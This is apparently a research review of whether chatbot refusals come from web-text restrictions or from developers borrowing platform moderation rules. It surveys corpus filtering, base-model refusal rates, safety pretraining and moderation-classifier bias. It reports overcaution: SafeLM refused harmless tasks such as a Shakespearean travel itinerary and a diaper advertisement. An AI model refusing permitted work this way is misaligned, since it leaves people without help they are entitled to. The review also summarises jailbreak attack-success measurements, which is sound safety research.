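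This experiment shows that pretraining text can cause the shift and that some post-training does not remove it. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, because Llama was trained on the state media last and later examples probably influence a model more. Commercial assistants also go through much more post-training.

Commercial models show the pattern expected from the experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

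The team then compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, relative to their answers in English. When the team repeated the comparison with newer models and 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and this favouring was −0.89. The comparison cannot rule out other causes. For example, people in some countries may write more respectfully about their leaders whether or not the state makes them.

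None of these tests measures whether models refuse. The answer comparisons measure only how favourable the answers are, and in the memorization test the researchers left out the phrases that a model refused to complete. The results support the second premise, that control over publishing leaves traces in training text, but provide little evidence for the third, that models learn to refuse from those traces. They also concern text that a government added, whereas payment firms and ratings boards publish very little about the material they restrict. Waight and colleagues describe censorship as the other half of state control but did not test the effect of the missing text.

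They expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. American platforms word their content policies consistently, but legal notices of all kinds make up a small part of web text, and the policies are mostly in English, the most common language in training data.

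A surplus can also grow because other publishers leave. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They separated outlets with government-controlled editorial lines from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the rise since late 2024 probably came from publishers opting out of web crawlers, since independent outlets' pages fell several-fold while controlled outlets' changed far less. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, although Voice of America's parent agency had only just moved into the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

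This may not matter much in English, because state media of both kinds made up only 0.2 to 0.6% of all pages. In Uyghur they made up 17.8%, and more than half of those pages came from controlled outlets. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% in CulturaX, but Li, Haider and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, and most of the copied text is elsewhere. They supplied the articles to existing models as reference material for questions about disputed territories, rather than training a model on them, and the answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media was supplied.

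### Gaps, and the developers' own filters

A crawler cannot copy a post that moderators have already deleted, and moderators delete a great deal. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) drew on more than 3 million removed comments from 41,097 subreddits. Some deleted posts survive as copies elsewhere, and text missing from a corpus is difficult to measure. The gaps that developers create by filtering are easier to study, because some developers publish their filters and other researchers can rerun them.

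C4 is the best-documented case. Its makers started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded entire pages if they contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed, where omitting a word has little effect on users.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist to see what had been removed. The blocklist had cut about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 discarded pages by subject, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was especially likely to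 remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Software estimated the dialect from each page's wording, so these figures describe varieties of English and not their authors' identities. Other researchers found a similar bias in hate-speech classifiers.

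Since then, makers of open corpora have mostly blocked whole websites or used classifiers, often with a list compiled by someone else for another purpose. Penedo and colleagues filtered adult sites out of FineWeb with a blocklist of web addresses. They report that the makers of MassiveText, the corpus for a model called Gopher, used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains aimed at fraudulent and adult sites, including violent and gambling ones. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes filtering the OSCAR corpus with a blocklist usually used to control which sites pupils can open at school, so a standard meant for children can determine what text a model for adults is trained on.

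*Dolma* reused moderators' decisions directly. It dropped Reddit posts that moderators had removed or that the posters had marked as over 18, along with everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or had more than 10% of their posts tagged NSFW. It also deleted web sentences that classifiers scored as hateful or sexual, which removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the web text. A stricter setting would have removed about a third and raised benchmark scores, but left too little text.

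Legal restrictions can enter a corpus in the same way. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis et al., 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers blocked websites that authorities in the EU had banned for spreading propaganda or false information. They then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. They wanted to keep out anti-Ukrainian propaganda, which does real harm, but a filter that removes whole topics would also remove a Russian critic's account of the war.

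A good deal of adult text can remain after such filtering. Adult pages made up 1.1% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus after they applied RefinedWeb's filters, nearly twice the share of legal notices. Developers often then select pages for quality, and the adult share that remains depends heavily on the method. A filter that selects educational pages reduced it to almost nothing, while one that selects text resembling chatbot conversations raised it slightly, to 1.3%.

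General cleaning removes far more text than these topic filters do. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb's filters keep only 33.2% of the raw pages that pass the language check, and C4's keep 46.8%. Most of those filters' rules concern form, such as repetition or missing punctuation. The filters used for commercial models are often trade secrets, so open corpora are only a rough guide to what those models were trained on.

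### What a gap does to a model

Removing a topic from the training text could leave a model ignorant of it, bad at writing about it, or cautious about it. A model trained on no text about a drug's side effects cannot list them, and one trained on very few love scenes may write them badly, but only caution leads to refusals.

Filtering would make a model cautious about a subject only if it removed ordinary treatments of the subject but left the warnings about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus contains 900 erotic stories and 100 pages of rules and warnings about erotica. A word blocklist removes 810 of the stories but only 10 of the warnings, because the warnings use politer language. The training text then contains 90 of each, so warnings rise from a tenth of the material on the subject to half. Filters that delete policy text have the opposite effect. It is impossible to tell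 which effect is larger without a count of the warnings.

None of these corpus studies tested whether removing a topic makes a model more cautious about it. Dodge and colleagues predict that models will do poorly on text by and about the groups whose pages the blocklist removed, but they did not train a model to check. Penedo and colleagues did train models on differently filtered text, and so did *Dolma*, but both scored them on general tests such as choosing the right ending for a passage.

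The closest evidence that gaps in training text cause ignorance comes from *Dolma*, which compares small models trained on six different corpora. Models trained only on web crawls such as C4 were worse at predicting varied kinds of text than models trained on a mixture of sources. But the corpora differ in much more than their topic filters, so missing topics may not explain the result.

A direct test would train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include a topic, then give both models the same post-training. Researchers could then compare what the models know about the topic, how well they write about it and how often they refuse. Dodge and colleagues released versions of C4 with and without blocklist filtering in 2021, so the text for such an experiment already exists.

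## Do models learn to refuse before safety training?

The third premise of the inheritance claim is that models learn to refuse from traces of restriction in web text. If this is true, a base model should refuse some requests before any safety training.

Base models refuse fairly often, even before safety training, though it is much less clear that they learned this from the web's restrictions. Researchers used to assume that models learned to refuse only in post-training. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, called refusal a behaviour "developed exclusively during fine-tuning".

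### The first measurements

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. (B stands for billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Each base model and its post-trained chat version received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

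A base model only continues text, so Kissane and colleagues made each request look like the start of a conversation. They labelled the request as the user's, added a label for the assistant's reply and let the model write what came next. Gemma mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until they changed the labels slightly. Small edits like this can change a base model's output a great deal, and they advise against relying heavily on the exact rates.

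They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and they also read responses as a check. This method misses refusals worded differently, including most deflections. It can also overcount refusals, because a model that writes "I'm sorry, I don't understand" may be unable to do the task.

The low refusal rate for harmless requests matters as much as the 48% for harmful ones, because a model that apologised at random would refuse both equally often. These models were therefore responding to something about the harmful requests. It could have been the harm itself, the topic, the alarming words or the difficulty, since working malware is harder to write than a thank-you letter.

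Kissane and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues (2024) with earlier results that showed the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B refusing. More recently, in *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusals of harmful requests from BeaverTails, another public set. The base version of Llama 3 8B refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. This threefold gap would be surprising if the refusals came from a norm in the web text that all three companies used. It may reflect differences in how the companies prepared their text.

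### Had the models read ChatGPT's answers?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A base model trained on text written after that may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, and so indirectly from OpenAI's rules.

Developers may also have introduced refusals more directly, through their choice of pretraining data. Readers of the article by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining text and had added "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Qwen2 is the successor to Qwen 1.5. A model pretrained this way has already been trained on examples of following instructions before post-training begins. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which could have left a larger share of passages in which someone declines a request. Kissane and colleagues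 accepted the point and added it to their list of limitations.

LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because all its web text dates from before November 2022. Sources that might be newer, such as code and books, made up less than a tenth of its training data and probably contained few chatbot refusals. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Llama 2, one of the models that Qi and colleagues tested, has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022.

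Pythia 12B was trained on even older text, and a commenter on the article reported that it refused 13% of harmful requests. It cannot have copied those refusals from ChatGPT, because its training corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, also searched the Pile for "as an AI language model", a phrase that often began ChatGPT's disclaimers, and found no occurrences in 383 billion tokens.

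Pretraining on some chatbot text may not be enough to make a model refuse, either. Šekrst also searched Dolma, which does include chatbot transcripts, and found the phrase 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 700 times in 2.6 trillion tokens. The phrase appeared 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the data used to post-train OLMo 2, an open model pretrained largely on Dolma.

OLMo 2 follows the same pattern. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tried 60 harmful prompts on successive versions of the 1B model. The base model showed "little refusal behavior", while every later version refused nearly all of the prompts. The model's small size probably doesn't explain this, since Qwen 1.5 0.5B is half the size and did refuse. The phrase Šekrst counted is only a rough guide to how many refusals a corpus contains, since a chatbot can decline without mentioning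 that it is an AI.

| Base model | Could it have read ChatGPT's answers? | Harmful requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | Almost certainly not | About half | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B | No | 13% | Comment under the same article |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | Probably | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
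| OLMo 2 1B | Yes | Few | Labunets |

The studies used different requests and counted refusals differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the older and newer models' refusal rates overlap so much that ChatGPT's answers can't be the whole explanation.

They may explain the style of the newer refusals. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would. LLaMA 1 7B tended to give short, blunt refusals, while its chat version, Vicuna, explained at length why the request was wrong. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the internal signal behind LLaMA's refusals, it often responded that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it, which they call an "incompetent refusal".

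Responses that look like refusals but come from inability are a problem for the inheritance claim. LLaMA 1 7B was weak by later standards and sometimes just repeated the instruction. It probably could not have written working malware, though it could have written an insulting message. Kissane and colleagues did not count inability separately from unwillingness, so the true refusal rate may be well below half.

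Such answers could also come from help forums, where people often reply that they can't help or don't know how to do something. A model that learned to say "Sorry, I can't help with that" from those replies would have learned it from the web, but not from the web's content restrictions.

Base models also sometimes fail to either refuse or comply. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the three models that Yu and colleagues tested complied with between 33% and 48% of requests. Mistral complied with 42% of the HarmBench requests and refused only 16% of the BeaverTails requests. The two sets are not directly comparable, but the figures suggest that many of Mistral's responses were irrelevant to the request.

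### Predicting what an assistant would say

A base model that sees the label "assistant" predicts what an assistant would write next. Assistants in books, films and offices generally don't help people commit crimes, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction even if the model has no tendency of its own to avoid the subject. A commenter on the article by Kissane and colleagues wrote that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

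The Pythia test gives this reading some support. The 13% rate came from a prompt with plain labels for the user and the assistant. The commenter then added Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The requests and the model's training stayed the same, but Pythia now refused every harmful request.

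But many of those refusals were incompetent, and the commenter gave no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same introduction. If Pythia refused those just as often, the 100% rate would be little evidence that it treats harmful requests differently. Running the harmless requests too would show whether the two rates differ.

Šekrst's work on how models describe themselves also fits the idea that the assistant is a character the model plays. In 42,500 continuations by a small Pythia model, only 62 contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and all 62 were accidental. The base version of OLMo 2 1B wrote about chatbots in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It spoke as an AI far less often, and in 74% of those cases the prompt had asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. After post-training, it spoke as an AI about twice as often as it wrote about one. These are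 small models, and the questions concerned consciousness rather than harmful requests. Still, the results suggest that a base model can imitate how a chatbot talks before post-training makes it do so by default.

What people write about AI systems can also affect how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding more text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data substantially reduced the resulting model's misaligned actions. An assistant's refusals may therefore come partly from stories and articles about how assistants ought to behave.

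Under this reading, the model could still inherit restrictions, but they would be norms about how assistants behave. If it refuses because decent assistants don't help with crimes, it has learned ordinary morality, and its refusals will tend to depend on whether a request is harmful. It may also have learned that an office assistant wouldn't write a sex scene for a client. That would produce the over-refusal that the inheritance claim predicts, but the cause would be workplace manners rather than a ratings board or a payment firm. Relabelling the speaker as a novelist should then remove the refusal, whereas a refusal based on a norm about the content itself should remain.

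### Recognising a harmful request

Even a base model that rarely refuses may be able to tell which requests are harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in chat models depend largely on a single pattern of internal activity. In the corresponding base models, the same pattern already separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Post-training seems to connect this existing signal to refusal.

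Some base models already have this connection. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the pattern, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. Suppressing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that their base and chat versions refuse by the same mechanism. Suppressing it did not have this effect in LLaMA.

Contamination might explain that difference. The two models whose base and chat versions share a mechanism may have been trained on chatbot refusals, while LLaMA, which works differently, almost certainly wasn't. Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA's weaker general ability could also be responsible, and three models are too few to separate the two causes.

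In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They trained four base models on an assistant's answers but left out the requests. Some of the answers were refusals that explained which safety policy applied. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on both requests and answers, although they needed more examples. The two groups had similar rates of refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

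To do this, the models must already have been able to tell which requests suited a refusal. But the training answers named the forbidden activity, so a model could match "I can't help with weapons" to a question about weapons without judging any consequences. The experiment shows that models can recognize such requests before safety training, but because the researchers supplied the refusals, it doesn't show whether web text teaches models to refuse.

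Learning to distinguish harmful from harmless requests would help a model predict text, because people write about poisoning a neighbour differently from how they write about baking a cake. Recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate abilities, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the ability to recognise harm can survive after the ability to refuse has weakened. The third premise depends on the ability to refuse.

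### Writing refusals into the pretraining text

A model does seem to learn from refusals in its pretraining text if there are enough of them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took web pages that software had rated as seriously harmful and had a language model turn them into conversations, a collection they called RefuseWeb. In each conversation, one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, gives a reason and, where suitable, offers an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, which might help a model learn that refusing isn't only something assistants do.

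For a second collection, Moral Education, the researchers turned those conversations into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. They also rewrote less harmful pages to add context. For example, they turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

Researchers pretrained versions of a 1.7B model on different data mixtures, then gave them all post-training that included refusals. After this, attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, was close to zero for every version. The researchers then trained the models further on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured attack success again.

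| Pretraining text | Attack success after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same plus Moral Education | 20.0% |

The refusal conversations lowered attack success by 8.5 percentage points, and the moral articles lowered it by another 5.1. Adding tags to mark harmful passages brought attack success down to about 8%. The base models also differed before any post-training. The one trained on ordinary text completed 44% of harmful prompts and the one with all the safety measures completed 11%, although a model can fail to complete a harmful prompt without refusing it.

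The row for the safest text shows that removing unsafe text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This result doesn't support the idea that deleting a subject teaches a model to refuse it. But one experiment can't settle the matter, particularly since their filter removed text for being harmful, while a word blocklist removes it for being rude.

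Maini and colleagues called the finished model SafeLM. In their own test on 300 harmless requests that sounded controversial, the safety measures did not increase over-refusal, although they acknowledge a modest trade-off in their introduction. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a larger one in *Beyond Safe Data*. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, saying the style was not "culturally appropriate" for planning a trip. It also refused to write an advertisement for a more comfortable diaper, saying it would not help promote products, especially those for children.

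Li, Tang and colleagues judged SafeLM's answers helpful on 89% of 300 ordinary requests, compared with 94% for a model of the same size that had no safety measures in pretraining beyond ordinary filtering. They blame over-refusal for this difference of about 15 requests and for SafeLM's poor score on a test of following precise instructions.

The diaper refusal looks like the kind of absorbed norm the inheritance claim describes, because the mention of children seems to have mattered more than any harm the advertisement could do. But SafeLM had also been through safety post-training, with different data from the model it was compared with, so pretraining may not be the cause. Its pretraining text was also unlike the ordinary web, because the researchers had deliberately filled it with refusals, using a list of harms that ranged from hacking and fraud to "sexual or adult content". If SafeLM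 avoids adult subjects, it may well have learned to do so from that list.

Li, Tang and colleagues tried a different method on their own models. At regular intervals in the pretraining text, they inserted a short verdict on whether the preceding passage was safe, with a category if it wasn't. The resulting base model completed 2.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 9.9% for one trained on text from the same source without the verdicts.

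Keeping the habit through post-training was harder. Under one standard attack, the share of harmful requests that each version fulfilled depended on where the verdicts had appeared:

| Where the model saw the verdicts | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 65% |
| Post-training only | 18% |
| Both | 7% |

The verdicts in pretraining helped only when post-training continued them. This gives reason to doubt the fourth premise, that an absorbed tendency survives post-training. A habit of refusing might survive better than these verdicts, since ordinary safety training also rewards refusals. It would then be hard to tell how much of the final behaviour came from the web and how much from the developer, because each would have strengthened the other's effect.

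The same study shows the effect of missing text more clearly in a small artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. When the researchers removed only the statements about which drug would cause a given harm, the model could still work out many of the answers under attack. When they removed every mention of harmful effects, successful attacks almost disappeared, but the model had become less knowledgeable rather than more cautious, and its accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

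These experiments show that models can learn to refuse from pretraining text that researchers write for that purpose. Nobody appears to have tested whether removal notices and site rules have the same effect as conversations in which one person says no to another.

### The missing test

The most direct test of the third premise would compare how often a base model refuses different kinds of request. No such comparison has been found, although researchers have continued to measure base models into 2026. An overall refusal rate such as 48% cannot show whether a model refuses to write a sex scene more often than it refuses to help someone manipulate a relative.

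Sorting the existing results would not help much. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories. If a model refused five of the ten requests in one category, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate would run from about 24% to 76%. Most of the requests are also both harmful and widely forbidden, so the results would not show which explanation is right.

A better test would use models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, such as Pythia and LLaMA 1, and tasks simple enough for them to do. One group of requests would be harmless but heavily restricted, such as love scenes between adults or jokes with swearing. Another would be harmful but hardly restricted, such as letters pressing a relative to change a will. A third group, neither harmful nor restricted, would show how often the models fail at writing tasks of similar difficulty. The test would need about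 80 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 40%.

They should also run every request with several speakers, including an assistant and a novelist. If the models refused the love scenes more often than the letters with every speaker, that would be the first direct support for the third premise. If the models refused only when the speaker was an assistant, they would be predicting how an assistant character would respond. And if they wrote the love scenes as readily as the third group, finished chatbots' over-refusal of such scenes would have to come from something developers added later.

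## The rival route: developers who adopted platform rules

Chatbots may refuse much of what web moderators used to delete because AI companies adopted the moderators' rules. This is the weaker version of the inheritance claim, and the strongest rival to the idea that models absorb prohibitions from web text. A company could borrow a platform's list of forbidden categories, hire the people who wrote or applied it, or reuse the platform's software and data. The resulting refusals would look much like those a model had absorbed from web text.

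### From platform rules to AI hazard lists

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a list of the content it wanted to detect. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation classifier with five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Large platforms already had rules on all five. The paper cites YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems as examples and offers a "blueprint" for building similar ones elsewhere. It also says OpenAI's customers may want to "reduce brand risk", which had been the advertisers' motive on YouTube.

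The list's omissions are better evidence of copying than its contents, because anyone worried about harm would have included threats and self-harm anyway. The list has no category for instructions on making weapons, breaking into computers or defrauding people. That is odd for a program that answers questions, but natural for a forum, where moderators mostly judge whether a post is abusive or explicit. The omissions could also have other explanations. Language models in 2022 could give little useful help with weapons, and OpenAI may have forbidden such requests in its written rules without training a classifier to find them.

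Meta released its own classifier, Llama Guard, in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) call reusing online moderation tools "a reasonable starting point" but list the tools' shortcomings. One is that they do not distinguish what a user asks from what an assistant supplies, a distinction that does not arise with forum posts. Llama Guard's six categories include illegal weapons, controlled substances and criminal planning, so they cover practical help as well as offensive words.

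A broader list came from MLCommons, an industry and research association, whose working group was open to anyone. *AILuminate* (2025) sets out the 12 hazard categories that MLCommons uses to test chatbots. They include weapons of mass destruction, defamation, and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. The sexual content category is optional, because in some products such content may be a wanted feature "that poses no hazard". The list describes hazardous content, and MLCommons did not design it to assess the risk of actual harm.

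The table compares these lists with a summary of large platforms' rules and with the policy categories that Dai and colleagues give for OpenAI at the time of GPT-5. "Yes" means the rules cover the subject, though they may allow some of it.

| Content | Large platforms | OpenAI, 2022 | Llama Guard, 2023 | MLCommons, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes |
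| Sexual content involving minors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, as a crime | Not listed |
| Graphic violence | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not listed |
| Weapons | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | As illicit activity |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Not named | Yes | As illicit activity |
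| Personal data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Spam | Yes | No | No | No | Not listed |

Sexual content, hate and self-harm appear in every column. Spam is by far the largest category in platforms' removal counts, but it appears only in the first column, probably because spam is a problem of volume and a chatbot sends each answer to one person. Developers therefore adapted the platforms' rules to a different product.

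*BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, gives the clearest record of one list drawing on others. It took mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and derived its other eight categories from a review of earlier lists, including OpenAI's from 2022. The older subjects passed from list to list, while AI regulators supplied some of the newer ones. Manipulation had no category of its own on the earlier lists in the table, although MLCommons covered intimidation and psychological abuse as crimes. A letter pressing a relative to change a will, for example, would have been easy to miss under any of those lists.

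*Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) matched 15 of the 18 categories in a later version of OpenAI's moderation tool to a scheme designed for social media posts. The citations are stronger evidence of copying than this overlap, though a paper can cite YouTube's system without adopting YouTube's rules.

### Shared companies, staff and data

Some AI developers already had platform rules of their own to draw on. Google runs YouTube and builds Gemini, and Meta runs Facebook and builds Llama. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024. Five of the tools came from companies with several products, and four of those companies had general terms of service with content rules that also applied to the AI tool. This is direct evidence for the developer route, at least at those companies.

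Their wider finding, that AI policies resemble those of online communities, should be read with some caution. They began their analysis with headings from an earlier study of platform policies and added others as they read, which made similarities in structure easier to find. They also found differences. AI companies regulate what the user types as well as what the tool produces, and some of their restrictions go further than a platform's would. Before the 2024 US election, for example, ChatGPT declined more than 250,000 requests for images of the political campaigns, though such images are common on social media in any election year.

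Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content standards, led trust and safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2023. His career alone does not show how common such moves were or which rules OpenAI adopted as a result. The link between platforms and AI companies is closer among the workers who apply the rules. Dai and colleagues cite research showing that contract workers train AI systems' filters, much as contract workers moderate social media, and that they also suffer from repeated exposure to disturbing material.

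Borrowed data left the most distinctive traces of the platforms. In testing, Markov and colleagues found that their classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, which they think happened because many of its examples of hate were tweets from academic collections. Hashtags are harmless and no policy forbids them, so the most plausible source of this error is platform data.

Developers still have practical reasons to use such data. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses to screen both users' questions to chatbots and the answers. Of its 26,207 training texts, 20,333 were comments from Singaporean forums and Reddit communities. A version trained only on local comments had an average F1 score of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on public English datasets. Forum data is hard to replace because it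 contains the slang and mixed languages that Singaporeans use.

### How a category becomes behaviour

A content category affects a classifier only once people have labelled examples of it. OpenAI's 2022 rules divided sexual content into levels, treating even legal erotica as undesired but medical and educational material as acceptable. Labellers applied these definitions to thousands of texts, and OpenAI held regular meetings to settle their disagreements. Where the instructions were vague, labellers used their own judgement, and the classifier learned from inconsistent labels.

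Many of the categories are also rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so labelling prompts at random would have wasted most of the labellers' time. OpenAI instead used its current classifier to select texts whose scores were either high or uncertain. About 40% of these texts violated a rule, compared with 3.4% of random ones. However, what the classifier has already been trained to flag influences which texts people check next.

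Meta's procedure was simpler. Its researchers took users' opening messages from a collection Anthropic had made to study harmlessness, and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers. Meta's in-house testers then labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to a category. The finished program reads the policy along with each conversation, so a developer can add or remove a category without retraining the program. A product that uses a filter like this can quickly change what it blocks without changing the underlying model.

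Developers can also use a classifier to shape the model itself, by removing pretraining text, choosing examples for post-training or scoring the model's answers. A model rewarded for satisfying the classifier will learn its rules, including the questionable ones, along with its mistakes. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, for example, Llama Guard's guidelines class any answer without links to health resources as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". A model trained to meet that standard would learn to give a distressed person a helpline number, whether or not it also offered comfort.

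The developer route still depends partly on pretraining. OpenAI's classifier began as a GPT model and Meta's as Llama 2, both pretrained on large amounts of text. Markov and colleagues report that their classifier may give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her", which they attribute to bias in internet data. A company can therefore write a neutral rule against sexual content but enforce it with a classifier that learned from the web what counts as sexual.

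### Whose writing the classifiers blocked

Before the 2022 classifier, OpenAI had a cruder filter for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models. *A Survey on GPT-3* (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022) describes how it sorted the model's output into safe, sensitive and unsafe. The survey cites a case, reported by the researcher Katy Ilonka Gero, in which the filter marked an entirely positive text containing the word "lesbian" as unsafe. OpenAI's documentation warned of false alarms, and one example can't show how often they occurred, but the error resembles that of the word blocklist that removed pages about sexual orientation from the C4 corpus.

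Early versions of its successor had similar faults, such as classifying the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, OpenAI filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with groups of people to make hateful examples and with objects, such as a black blanket, to make non-hateful ones. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the classifier's average score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 would be perfect.

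Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested how widespread such errors are. They ran about 568,000 texts through five moderation services and counted only the errors in which a service flagged a text it should have allowed. Most of the texts were online comments. About 24,000 were closer to what people ask chatbots to write, mainly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They treated a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or the episode had an equivalent television rating.

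They tagged texts related to any of nine identity groups, then divided each group's error rate by the rate for all acceptable texts. A ratio of 2 means a service wrongly flagged texts about the group at twice its overall rate. For Google's service and Perspective, which return scores, they compared median scores instead. The table gives the group with the highest ratio for each service.

| Service | Online comments | Plots and other AI-related text |
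|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Claude with a moderation prompt | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Google Cloud | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

The ratios can make a small problem look large. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of the acceptable texts in the second group, so a ratio of 5.05 for texts about men means it wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable ones. Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of acceptable texts about men, against 8% overall. The high ratios for men may reflect genre more than identity, because films that people tag as being about men may contain more fighting. The results for non-Christian religions are harder to dismiss, since every service was more likely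 to flag texts about them, or gave those texts higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for length and the type of dataset.

The reasons for flagging followed stereotypes. The services were more likely to label texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hate, and texts about sexual orientation, straight or gay, as sexual. No published policy treats disability as self-harm. The classifiers probably learned the association from their training text, which fits the rival explanation, absorption from the web. But the classifiers are separate programs from chatbots, so their errors don't show that a chatbot would refuse the same texts.

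Perspective, the only one of the five tools built purely for online comments, did best overall. If AI companies had simply inherited the bias of older moderation tools, the oldest kind of tool should have been among the worst. Perspective's developers had spent years working on bias, which suggests that a company's own effort matters more than the tool's origin.

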